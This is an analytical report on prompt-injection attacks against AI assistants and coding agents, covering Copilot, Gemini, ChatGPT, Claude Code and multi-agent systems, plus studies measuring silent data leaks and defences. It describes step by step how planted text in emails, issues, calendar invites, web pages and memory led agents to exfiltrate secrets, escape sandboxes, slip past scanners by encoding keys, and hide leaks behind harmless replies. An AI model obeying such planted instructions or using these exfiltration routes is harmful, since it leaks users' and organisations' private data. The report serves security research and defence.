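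The injected request told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Microsoft had a control for images here too, which converted the answer into a form that the browser would show as plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answer while writing it, so the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared and sent out the title before the control ran.

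The content security policy still blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, which can fetch a picture from a given address to search for similar ones. The model wrote a Bing address that contained the attacker's address, and Bing passed the data on, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

Varonis says an attacker could have taken email contents, meeting details and private files, but the attack it describes in detail took only an email's subject line. That can still be serious because some services put login codes there, and Varonis used the theft of a victim's login code as its example. SearchLeak was easier to notice than EchoLeak. The victim could see Copilot working on a request they had not typed, and the answer might look odd, but by then the data had already leaked.

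In both attacks, the attacker's text entered the system as the user's request, so training a model to give users more authority than web pages or emails would not lead it to refuse. The software wrongly treated the text of a link as something the user had chosen to ask. Asking the user to confirm any request that came from a link would address that error directly.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Its numerical scores indicate a lower severity. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to act. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, gave it 7.5, assuming the victim did not have to act. The published attack needed one click, which matches Microsoft's assumption.

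### Leaks disclosed since August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on 18 August, describes another one-click attack on consumer Copilot. The researchers found it partly by asking Copilot why a link could not run a request without the user's approval. In its answers, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the request ran as soon as the page loaded.

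Some users had connected Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. The attacker's request could make Copilot search these services and then summarise a web page whose address contained the results, which sent them to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The request for the web page looked like any other that Copilot makes, and encoding the data could help hide it from filters that search for passwords.

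Varonis also showed that a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The summary looked normal, but the instruction affected later conversations until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one example, it made Copilot describe a software vulnerability as harmless. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that memory could reinfect a model, but only on a mock-up.

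Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. United Nations University identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8, and says it affects only the consumer product. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks, though an outside company would have been unlikely to see any.

The data-security company Rubrik developed ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rubrik researcher Ori Lahav presented it at a conference in August and again in Tokyo in November, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. The victim uploaded a document containing hidden instructions that made Copilot exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs code. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the underlying system did. Once the attack escaped the sandbox, the attacker could type requests to the victim's Copilot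 from another screen and read the answers, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document. Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in February. Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team was part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and now works as Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a successor to EchoLeak. The researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

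All three attacks began with an email, which the victim did not have to open, and each used a different way out:

- Copilot put private data in an image address, and Bing forwarded it to the attacker's server (CVE-2026-124115, fixed on 15 November).
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address with private data in it. Microsoft's background software later opened the address (CVE-2026-124132, fixed on 11 November).
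- Copilot ran code in its sandbox that sent the data straight to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501, fixed on 17 September).

An attacker could have combined all three, but the researchers did not demonstrate this. Cato knew of no affected customers. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the files went to the company's online storage and could leak data after the chat had ended. It also says Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as blocking outbound traffic.

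### Which weaknesses returned after the 2025 fix

| Attack | Product | What the victim did | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Clicked a link | Copilot fetched a web address | By mid-January 2026 |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Uploaded a document | Connection from beneath the code sandbox | April 2026 |
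| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | Image request through Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Clicked a link | Copilot fetched a web address | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Used Copilot normally | Image request through Bing, a generated file or sandboxed code | September to November 2026 |

The attacks repeat each other most clearly in how they used the content security policy. The list Ravia printed in 2025 already approved both Teams and Bing. Microsoft closed the route through Teams, but a year later SearchLeak used Bing in the same way. Cato's researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, and one of those flaws used Bing again. The two Bing attacks may have relied on different Bing functions, but Microsoft had evidently not removed every approved service that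 would forward a request to a stranger's server.

The classifier also failed again in ReLeak. As in EchoLeak, Copilot rejected obvious orders but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Better training data may reduce this problem without ending it, because an attacker can always find another ordinary way to phrase a request.

Several other controls worked only under narrow conditions. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed recognised only one form of Markdown, the safeguard that Reprompt bypassed checked only the first request, and the image control that SearchLeak bypassed ran only after the answer was finished. These are conventional, correctable programming errors. Checking every outgoing request as it is sent would cover all three cases.

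Copilot has meanwhile gained abilities that give data new ways to leak. Browsers enforce content security policies, so a policy cannot stop Microsoft's background software from opening an address in a file or restrict code in a sandbox. Microsoft would need to control outbound traffic from both. ChatMate and ReLeak both show that a sandbox described as isolated may not be.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but the fact that zero-click theft by email was possible again, partly through a service on the 2025 list, supports the criticism. This does not show that Copilot was as easy to attack in 2026 as in 2025. Cato's agents may have needed many more attempts than Aim Labs did, and the number of published flaws depends partly on how many researchers are looking. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on ReLeak,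 the public records for the Bing and generated-file flaws were still empty, so outsiders could not use them to check whether Microsoft had closed those routes completely or only blocked the specific attacks Cato reported.

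## Leaks that pass through calendars, code repositories and other agents

Most of the Copilot attacks ended with a request to the attacker's server, so checking every outgoing request could have stopped them. Such a check does not help when the data stays in a service that the attacker also uses. An assistant may write the data to a shared calendar or a public code repository, where an outsider can read it. It may also save the attacker's text to its own memory or pass it to another agent, which then acts on the text as if it came from a trusted source.

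### A meeting invitation and the event Gemini wrote

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read a user's Google Calendar and add events to it. According to The Hacker News, the attack began with an ordinary invitation and went through these steps:

1. Google Calendar received the attacker's invitation, which had instructions in its description, and stored it with the victim's other events.
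2. The victim later asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini received the question along with the calendar data, including the attacker's description.
3. Gemini summarised the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and passed the summary to Calendar as the description of a new event.
4. Gemini gave the victim a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

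Gemini wrote to a calendar, as the user had allowed it to, and the calendar's sharing settings gave the attacker access without Gemini contacting an outside server. The permission to create events therefore supplied the third part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send data out, although it looks like a convenience. Praetorian, another security company, got an assistant to encode its system prompt and write it into form fields. The company concluded that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may carry data out, however well the developer has secured the chat window.

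The invitation's wording gave a filter little to detect. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's description of it as a request a user could plausibly make. People often ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. The request was harmful only because it came from a stranger and Gemini carried it out with the victim's permissions.

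The victim had to ask about their schedule, but that is ordinary use of the product, so the attack counts as zero-click, and Miggo says it required no action from the victim. The leak was also silent because the reply looked normal, though a careful user might have noticed an unfamiliar event. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. Neither report explains the fix, gives a success rate or identifies anyone who lost data this way. Keeping every event that Gemini creates private until the user shares it would close this route without limiting what Gemini can read.

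### Coding agents that hold a repository's keys

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs routine jobs such as testing code in response to events in a repository. For example, a job might run when someone opens a pull request or an issue, which is a thread for reporting an error or requesting a feature. A configuration file called a workflow defines each job, and GitHub runs it on a temporary computer called a runner. The runner often holds secrets such as passwords and access tokens in environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read.

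Many projects now include an AI agent in these workflows to review pull requests or sort issues. The agent reads text from strangers on a machine that holds the project's keys.

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes an attack on three of these agents. He found the first flaw himself and worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the other two. GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen secrets, so the attacker needed no server.

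| Agent | What it received | What it did | Where the secrets appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request, which the software pasted into the prompt unchecked | Ran commands that exposed the runner's secrets and returned them as a "security finding" | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title and comments of an issue, including a fake section of trusted content | Wrote out its own API key | A public comment on the issue |
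| GitHub Copilot agent | An issue with instructions in an HTML comment | Saved the secrets of running programs to a file, in encoded form | A file in a new pull request |

On a public repository, the attacker could read the final output in every case. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that after the theft from Claude Code Security Review, an attacker could also hide traces of the attack by giving the pull request a dull title, closing it and deleting the agent's comment.

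Copilot was the hardest target because GitHub had added three safeguards around the model. The first removed secrets from the environment of any command that Copilot ran. But Copilot's main program and a helper program on the same machine still had them, and a command could read the environments of both. The second safeguard scanned Copilot's changes for text that looked like a GitHub token, but encoding the tokens hid them from the scan. The third was a firewall that blocked connections to unapproved sites. GitHub itself was approved because Copilot has to send code there, so an ordinary pull request carried the tokens out.

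Guan argues that these attacks differ from most indirect injection because the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to ask the agent about a planted page. Opening a pull request or an issue can start the workflow at once, which makes the attack easier to time and repeat. Copilot is an exception because it begins work only after a maintainer assigns it the issue. GitHub also withholds secrets by default from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the repository, so Claude Code Security Review was exposed to strangers mainly where maintainers had changed that setting. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't estimate how many.

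### Bounties, partial fixes and public notices

Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether he could use it to steal something more sensitive, and he showed that he could obtain access keys. The company rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100. It then blocked the command he had used to list running programs, but Guan points out that another common command reveals the same information. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. That excludes code from strangers, which is where a project most needs a security review.

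Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to Gemini's system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the agent still had the same tools, so the basic risk remained. GitHub first closed his report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the software to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, describing the flaw as an "architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to reduce.

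When Lyons published her article on 15 April, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE number for these flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* made the same criticism. Guan worried that some projects had locked their workflows to an older version and might never learn that it was vulnerable.

Nine days later, Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action, but it covers different flaws. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a public vulnerability record, Gemini CLI automatically trusted settings files in its working folder, even if they came from a stranger's pull request. In a mode that skips approval prompts, it also ignored the maintainers' detailed list of permitted commands, so instructions injected into an issue could run any program even if the project had allowed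 only one harmless command. Google gave the flaws the maximum severity of 10 and credited researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security, not Guan's team. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the advisory as CVE-2026-12537.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a public record of a Claude Code flaw published in June, explains that the program's web-fetching tool had advance approval for every page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, including pages that an attacker controlled. SC Media reports that Novee used requests to its own Hugging Face repository to carry data out. Approving the whole site in advance repeated the mistake in Copilot's content security policy.

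The two later public notices about coding agents describe two other problems and do not cover what Guan reported. A project that relied on them could still be running a vulnerable version of the security reviewer.

### Trusting whoever opened the issue

Anthropic also offers a general GitHub Action that runs Claude Code for tasks such as answering comments and sorting issues. By default, only people with permission to change the repository can start it, which should keep strangers' text away from the agent. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed two ways around this rule.

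The first was an error in the permission check, which approved every GitHub App, a type of account for software, on the assumption that a maintainer must have installed it. But an app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An attacker could therefore create an app, use it to open an issue and have Claude Code process the text as trusted input. The action's own source repository used a similar workflow, and malicious code added there would have spread to every project that relied on the action.

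The second attack linked two workflows. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting new issues accepted them from anyone, and many projects had copied it. A separate workflow answered requests from trusted users and had much greater powers. RyotaK describes the following chain:

1. The sorting workflow passed the attacker's issue to Claude. The text tricked Claude into including an access token in the summary of its work.
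2. GitHub displayed the summary on a public page, where the attacker read the token. It allowed its holder to edit issues.
3. A trusted user opened an issue asking Claude for help. The attacker edited the issue before Claude fetched it.
4. The more powerful workflow checked who had opened the issue, found a trusted user and passed the edited text to Claude.
5. Claude revealed credentials that the attacker could exchange for the right to change the project's code.

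The check in step 4 correctly identified who had opened the issue, but it did not check who had written the text that Claude was about to read, which by then was somebody else. Either workflow would seem less dangerous if viewed alone, because the public one could not change code and the powerful one accepted requests only from trusted people.

RyotaK got Claude to follow instructions in an issue by making the text look like an error message from the tool that fetches issues. Claude responded as if the fetch had failed and ran the commands in the message to recover. Alibaba Cloud's notices to its customers' agents also arrived in place of an expected result.

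Anthropic fixed the permission check four days after RyotaK reported it in January 2026. It later hid the public summary by default, made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow started, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code launches. It paid him $4,800 in total. RyotaK still advises against opening these workflows to strangers. He says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

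According to RyotaK, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration on 17 February 2026 at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In *Clinejection*, the researcher adnanthekhan had traced a path from Cline's issue-sorting agent to the credentials for publishing its software. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in a cache, which GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster, and the workflow that published nightly test versions would then use those files. The nightly credentials could also publish the normal version, so an attacker could have distributed malware to millions of developers. Adnanthekhan says Cline addressed the problem only after he made it public, despite his earlier attempts to contact the company.

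Microsoft (2026) also found injection attempts in public repositories. One was in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests. The attacker submitted an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent found the right file, added an invisible image tag containing malicious code and proposed the change. If a maintainer had accepted it, the code would have run in the browsers of visitors to the documentation site and sent their login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test which texts worked. Unlike the planted text that Forcepoint found on web pages, this attempt got an agent to carry out the instructions, though not on the real project.

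Microsoft's researchers then found another gap in Anthropic's action. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still had them. The researchers got Claude to read the API key from a system file and alter it slightly before writing it out. The change kept GitHub's scanner from recognising the key and made Claude less likely to refuse. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week, in May 2026, by blocking access to several such files.

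The Copilot agent had failed in almost the same way, with secrets removed from the commands it ran but not from the main program. As long as the key is on the same machine as the agent, developers have to find and block every route to it. Microsoft recommends applying the Agents Rule of Two to these workflows and points to designs that isolate untrusted text from the environment where programs run.

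At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee showed that a single untrusted issue could compromise workflows that used agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) adds that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories under their default settings. These companies know their own products better than most customers do, so ordinary projects are unlikely to have configured them more safely.

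### Memory as a link between sessions

At Cline, a cache could carry an attacker's files from one job to a later one. An assistant's long-term memory can similarly carry an attacker's text between conversations. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user in one conversation and take them as input in another, often weeks later and on a different subject.

Two attacks by the security company Radware show what memory adds. The first, ShadowLeak, worked without memory and targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources to answer a question and can search a connected Gmail account. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes an email containing instructions in tiny or white type. Deep Research read the email with the rest of the inbox, then sent private data to the attacker without requiring the user to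 click anything.

The data left from OpenAI's computers, not the user's, so the user's employer could not have detected the leak by monitoring its own network. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, ChatGPT now refuses to add parameters, such as a name or number from an email, to a web address.

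Radware's second attack, ZombieAgent, got around the rule against altering addresses by using a list of ready-made ones. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* explains that the agent leaked data one character at a time. Suppose the attacker prepares 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. The agent can then spell out a name by opening the right addresses in order, without changing any of them. A twelve-character password takes twelve requests, and the attacker can reconstruct it from the server's log. The rule stops the agent from adding data to an address, but the choice of address can also carry data.

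Particle.news reports that OpenAI responded by restricting the agent from opening links that came from emails. Researchers later used a similar method on Claude. Willison (2026) describes a website that gave Claude alphabetical links and told it to spell its way to the user's profile by following them. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed them only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the site would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links found in pages it has fetched. This is a stronger remedy than inspecting each address because the attacker no longer chooses which links the tool can follow.

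ZombieAgent also planted rules in ChatGPT's memory. The complete chain had these stages:

1. The attacker sent the user an email or file with hidden instructions.
2. ChatGPT read it during an ordinary task and saved the attacker's rules to memory.
3. In a later conversation, ChatGPT read the rules from memory along with the user's new messages.
4. ChatGPT sent private information to the attacker, who no longer needed to send anything.

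EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's context window at the time. An attacker who gets rules saved in an assistant's memory can wait for information that did not exist when the email arrived, such as next month's contract. Deleting the original email would not remove those rules. SecurityWeek notes that companies connect ChatGPT to Gmail, GitHub, the project tracker Jira and Microsoft Teams, so later conversations could cover much of an employee's work.

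Moving the text to memory can also hide where it came from. Instructions that appeared beside a stranger's address in the email are now stored among facts that the user asked the assistant to remember. Unless the software records the source of each entry, the model has no way to tell the two apart. The user may not notice either, since few people regularly read what their assistant has saved.

Agents that keep their memory in ordinary files have a similar weakness. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, demonstrated this on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can control through WhatsApp or Telegram. A web page with hidden instructions caused OpenClaw to add the attacker's rules to one of its files. The agent then waited silently for further instructions from the attacker's server. A single visit to the page gave the attacker lasting control, a broader threat than the theft of one document.

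OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent in December 2025, and Radware disclosed it on 8 January 2026. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that data theft had already occurred, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary, which names no victim. The theft it describes may have been Radware's demonstration rather than a real attack. OECD's monitor also misreported how the Connecticut court used AI, so its claim of theft is weak evidence. The lack of a named victim does not rule out theft, however, because a leak from OpenAI's servers would have been very hard for a victim to discover.

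One defence is to stop an assistant from saving memories in any session where it has read outside content. This would be less convenient, because users could no longer ask it to remember the flight times in an airline's email. A milder defence would show the user each proposed memory and its source before saving it. The software would have to supply the source, because a description written by the model could repeat the attacker's version, as Claude Code's approval note did with the forged maintainer.

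### Why agents believe other agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output reaches the next immediately, and researchers first used this to make an attack spread. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. They emailed a mail assistant a prompt that made it copy the prompt into its replies, along with private data from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, later retrieved it and repeated the process. They tested Morris II on assistants they had built themselves, so the test showed that language models would pass the prompt on, but did not show that a commercial mail service would have allowed it. Chang and colleagues later spread an attack the same way with their planted emails.

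Unlike a worm, which needs each agent to repeat the attacker's text, a subtler attack needs only an accurate report from an agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next. It works through the messages that agents use to coordinate, such as reports of success or failure, without changing the agents' main output.

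To see how this might work, suppose a team has a coordinator, an agent that reads web pages and an agent that runs programs. A user asks for a summary of a page. The page contains text that resembles an error message, saying that the content will load only after a certain program has run. The information then passes through the team:

| Component | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
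| Web reader | The page, with the fake error | A report that the page will not load until the program runs |
| Coordinator | The web reader's report | An instruction to run the program |
| Program runner | The coordinator's instruction | The attacker's program, running on the user's machine |

The web reader reports an obstacle, which is part of its job, without obeying the page. The coordinator receives only this report, not the page, and acts on it because the developer told it to rely on its agents and deal with any problems they find. It then sends an order to the program runner, which is supposed to obey the coordinator. The attacker's text gains authority at each handover, first as a web page, then as an agent's report, and finally as the coordinator's order. Whoever controls the program can then read any file the program runner can.

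The web reader might also have seen clues on the page that its report leaves out, such as a strange address, broken formatting or an error message in an unlikely place. The report restates the claim in clean, professional language. This matters because Ye and colleagues found that a model's sense of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on its tag. The experiments by Kawada and Kellis are consistent with this, since models accepted wrong answers more readily from a tool than from a user. Neither study tested teams of agents, but another agent's report usually reaches the coordinator in much the same form as a tool result.

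Triedman and colleagues report that hijacking succeeds where earlier attacks fail against the same models and agent software. Malicious web pages got teams of GPT-4o agents to run the attacker's code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on how the coordinator worked. Newer models may resist these attacks better. Even so, the result suggests that testing each agent separately can give false reassurance, because an agent that refuses a command from an outside source may still carry it out when it comes from the coordinator.

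One defence has another model check whether each message between agents serves the user's original goal. In October 2025, Jha, Triedman and colleagues tested such defences in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* and got past them, even when advanced models did the checking. They argue that the checker has only partial information about what is happening and that serving a goal is too vague a test. In the example above, running the program seems to serve the user's goal because, according to the report, the page will not open without it. A checker strict enough to block every such step would also prevent the team of agents from solving real problems.

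Jha and colleagues proposed ControlValve, which specifies in advance which agents may call which others and in what order. It also sets rules for each call and blocks anything outside the plan. A plan for summarising a web page would not include the program runner, so the coordinator could not call it, however convincing the error report was. The protection is weaker for a task that requires running code, such as fixing a bug in a program. The plan must then allow the call, so only the rules for that call can stop the attacker's program from running on the user's machine.

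## Measuring leaks that the final answer does not show

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT showed that an assistant can send out private data while its answer looks normal. Most published accounts of these attacks don't report how often they worked, so readers can't tell how much a defence helps. Measuring either takes repeated trials, and each trial needs a log of everything that leaves the system, because the answer can look the same whether or not data leaked.

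Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, ran trials of this kind. The study came out in February from the online marketplace eBay.

### A page preview, a secret and a log

Willison (2024) explains that chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any web address that someone pastes into a conversation to show the page's title and a picture. Many assistants also fetch pages automatically and add their text, including descriptions that a browser doesn't display, to the context window. Lan and colleagues call an attack through this route "implicit prompt injection", a form of indirect injection in which the user neither asks for the planted text nor sees it.

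Their test agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page, cut each part to 500 characters and put the raw text into the context window, along with a made-up secret such as an API key. The model also had a tool that could request any web address. One local server supplied the malicious pages, and another acted as the attacker's server and logged every request.

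The researchers varied three things:

- The instructions were in the page's title, its hidden description, its body or the text of a link.
- The agent reached the page directly or through up to three redirects, which are replies that send a program on to another address.
- The instructions asked for the whole secret in one request or for four pieces in separate requests.

This gave 16 settings, with 30 runs of each. The main measure was the share of runs in which the attacker's server received anything:

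$$P(\text{egress})=\frac{\text{runs with at least one request to the attacker's server}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A second measure looks at what the requests contained:

$$\text{Leak@}k=\frac{\text{runs with any part of the secret in the first }k\text{ requests}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Lan and colleagues counted 423 leaks in 480 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of these, about 402 runs, the data left only through the network and the answer looked harmless. Checking only the answers would have caught about 21 leaks. Leaks were almost as common with direct delivery (210 in 240 runs) as with redirects (213 in 240).

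The count of 423 is probably too high, because P(egress) counts any request to the attacker's server, even one without the secret. The paper's Leak@1 figures imply that the first request carried secret material in 295 runs, or 61 percent. If those figures are right, the true share of runs with a leak is between 61 and 88 percent.

The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on clean pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server. This makes a faulty log unlikely, but the result was otherwise expected, because clean pages don't contain the attacker's address and the model could hardly have guessed it. Lan and colleagues conclude that outgoing requests are a very reliable sign of an attack. That holds in a testbed where the agent has no other reason to contact that server, but a company whose agents contact outside sites all day must first work out which requests are suspicious.

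### Private data in messages between agents

Answers can also fail to show a privacy leak when there is no attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, which didn't need it.

One study tested teams of agents on 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, using five models, and analysed 4,979 runs. Private data that the task did not require appeared in 27.2 percent of the teams' final answers and 68.8 percent of the messages between agents. Single agents included such data in 43.2 percent of their final answers. Dividing the work among several agents reduced leaks in the final answers but exposed more data overall.

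Data appeared somewhere it shouldn't have in 68.9 percent of runs. In 41.7 percent of runs, the final answer was clean but the agents' messages or shared memory contained data they should not have had, so checking only the answers would have missed about three-fifths of the runs with a violation. The paper's abstract gives the 41.7 percent as a share of violations rather than of all runs, which understates the problem.

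These figures measure exposure inside a system and are not comparable with the 88 percent in *Silent Egress*, because nobody outside necessarily received the data. But a message that carries a full medical record gives an attacker more to steal if one of the agents later follows a planted instruction.

### What splitting a secret gains and costs the attacker

Many companies use data-loss-prevention software, which searches outgoing traffic for passwords, card numbers and similar material. If it inspects each request separately, an attacker may get past it by having the model send a secret in pieces. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the agent sends a key in four pieces of four characters, each numbered so that the attacker's server can join them. Each piece resembles the routine codes that many websites collect. The example is slightly faulty because the key has 20 characters and the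 pieces contain only 16.

Splitting makes the attack less reliable. I can be seen in the paper's totals for the two methods, each based on 240 runs:

| Measure | Whole secret | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a request to the attacker's server | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Leak@1 | 0.967 | 0.263 |
| Leak@3 | 0.967 | 0.158 |

Lan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop from 238 runs to 185. The longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and each additional request is another chance for the model to make a mistake. The attacker's server received something in those 185 runs, but the attacker needs every piece of the key. The paper defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but gives no value for it, so we don't know how often the whole key leaked.

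The Leak@3 figure for split secrets cannot be right under the paper's own definition, because it is lower than Leak@1. Any run with secret material in its first request also has it in its first three. The Leak@1 figure also seems low. The definition counts any fragment, so if the agent usually sent a piece in its first request, Leak@1 should be close to 0.77. A detector that recognised only longer fragments might explain the low Leak@1, but not why Leak@3 is even lower.

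The paper's claim that splitting reduces leakage per request by 73 percent depends on these figures. Its abstract also says that splitting bypasses simple data-loss prevention, but the researchers tested their filters only on whole secrets. The reasoning is still sound, because a filter that looks for a complete key will not find one in a four-character piece. A defender would have to compare requests across a session or limit where requests can be sent.

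### The defence tests

Lan and colleagues compared defences in a single setting, with the instructions in the page's body, direct delivery and the secret sent whole. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
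| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The stricter system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands. It helped, but with 30 runs the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 49 to 81 percent. The delimiters, which marked the page's text as untrusted, had no measurable effect. Using both led to three fewer leaks than the stricter prompt alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

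The domain allowlist, which limits the sites the agent may contact, gave the clearest result. The agent tried to leak data in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every request. But the destination was evil-collector.net, which was not on the list of three company addresses and example.com. Any working allowlist would have blocked that site, so the test does not show how well an allowlist works when an attacker can use an approved site.

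The results for the other filters are harder to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should reduce leaks but not attempts. Yet attempts fell from 100 percent to 23 percent with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they do not explain how it could detect the monitoring.

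A model can learn about a filter if the software reports a block. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard can stop a request and tell the agent to find another way to help the user. This feedback could affect later attempts in the same run, but the first attempt would still count.

Lan and colleagues also suggest that the keyword filter caught only 23 percent of runs because the model sometimes encoded the secret. If so, some encoded secrets should have reached the attacker, but they report that none did. An unreported change to the set-up or a counting error may explain the discrepancy.

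The entropy filter has a further problem. It looks for random-looking values by calculating

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of the value's characters that are character *i*. It blocks values longer than ten characters if *H* is above 4.0. The key in the paper's example scores about 3.85, so the filter would let it through. It would also ignore four-character pieces, because they are too short.

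These runs did not test "redirect detection" on a redirect, since they all used direct delivery. The defense also blocks any address with the word "collect" in its path, and the attack addresses printed in the paper contain that word. An attacker could avoid this rule by renaming the page.

These tests support the paper's general argument that a rule enforced outside the model is more reliable than a request to the model, but they don't show that the keyword and entropy filters work.

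### The same leak in different words

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that a model may refuse or perform the same leak depending on how the page describes it. In the August study, an agent held a made-up session token and was told to send it only to one trusted host. Each trial paired a clean page with a malicious one, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token on the clean page and leaked it on the malicious page. The agent took one action per page, and its tools recorded the action without sending anything.

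The researchers first tried ten kinds of plainly worded attack, including direct orders, hidden text and encoded instructions. GPT-4o did not leak in any of 200 trials. They then disguised the leak as a technical requirement. One page presented the token as a checksum, a short code for verifying data, that belonged at the end of the summary. Another presented it as a value for a settings field, and others used destinations with names similar to the trusted host's. GPT-4o leaked every time on two of these pages.

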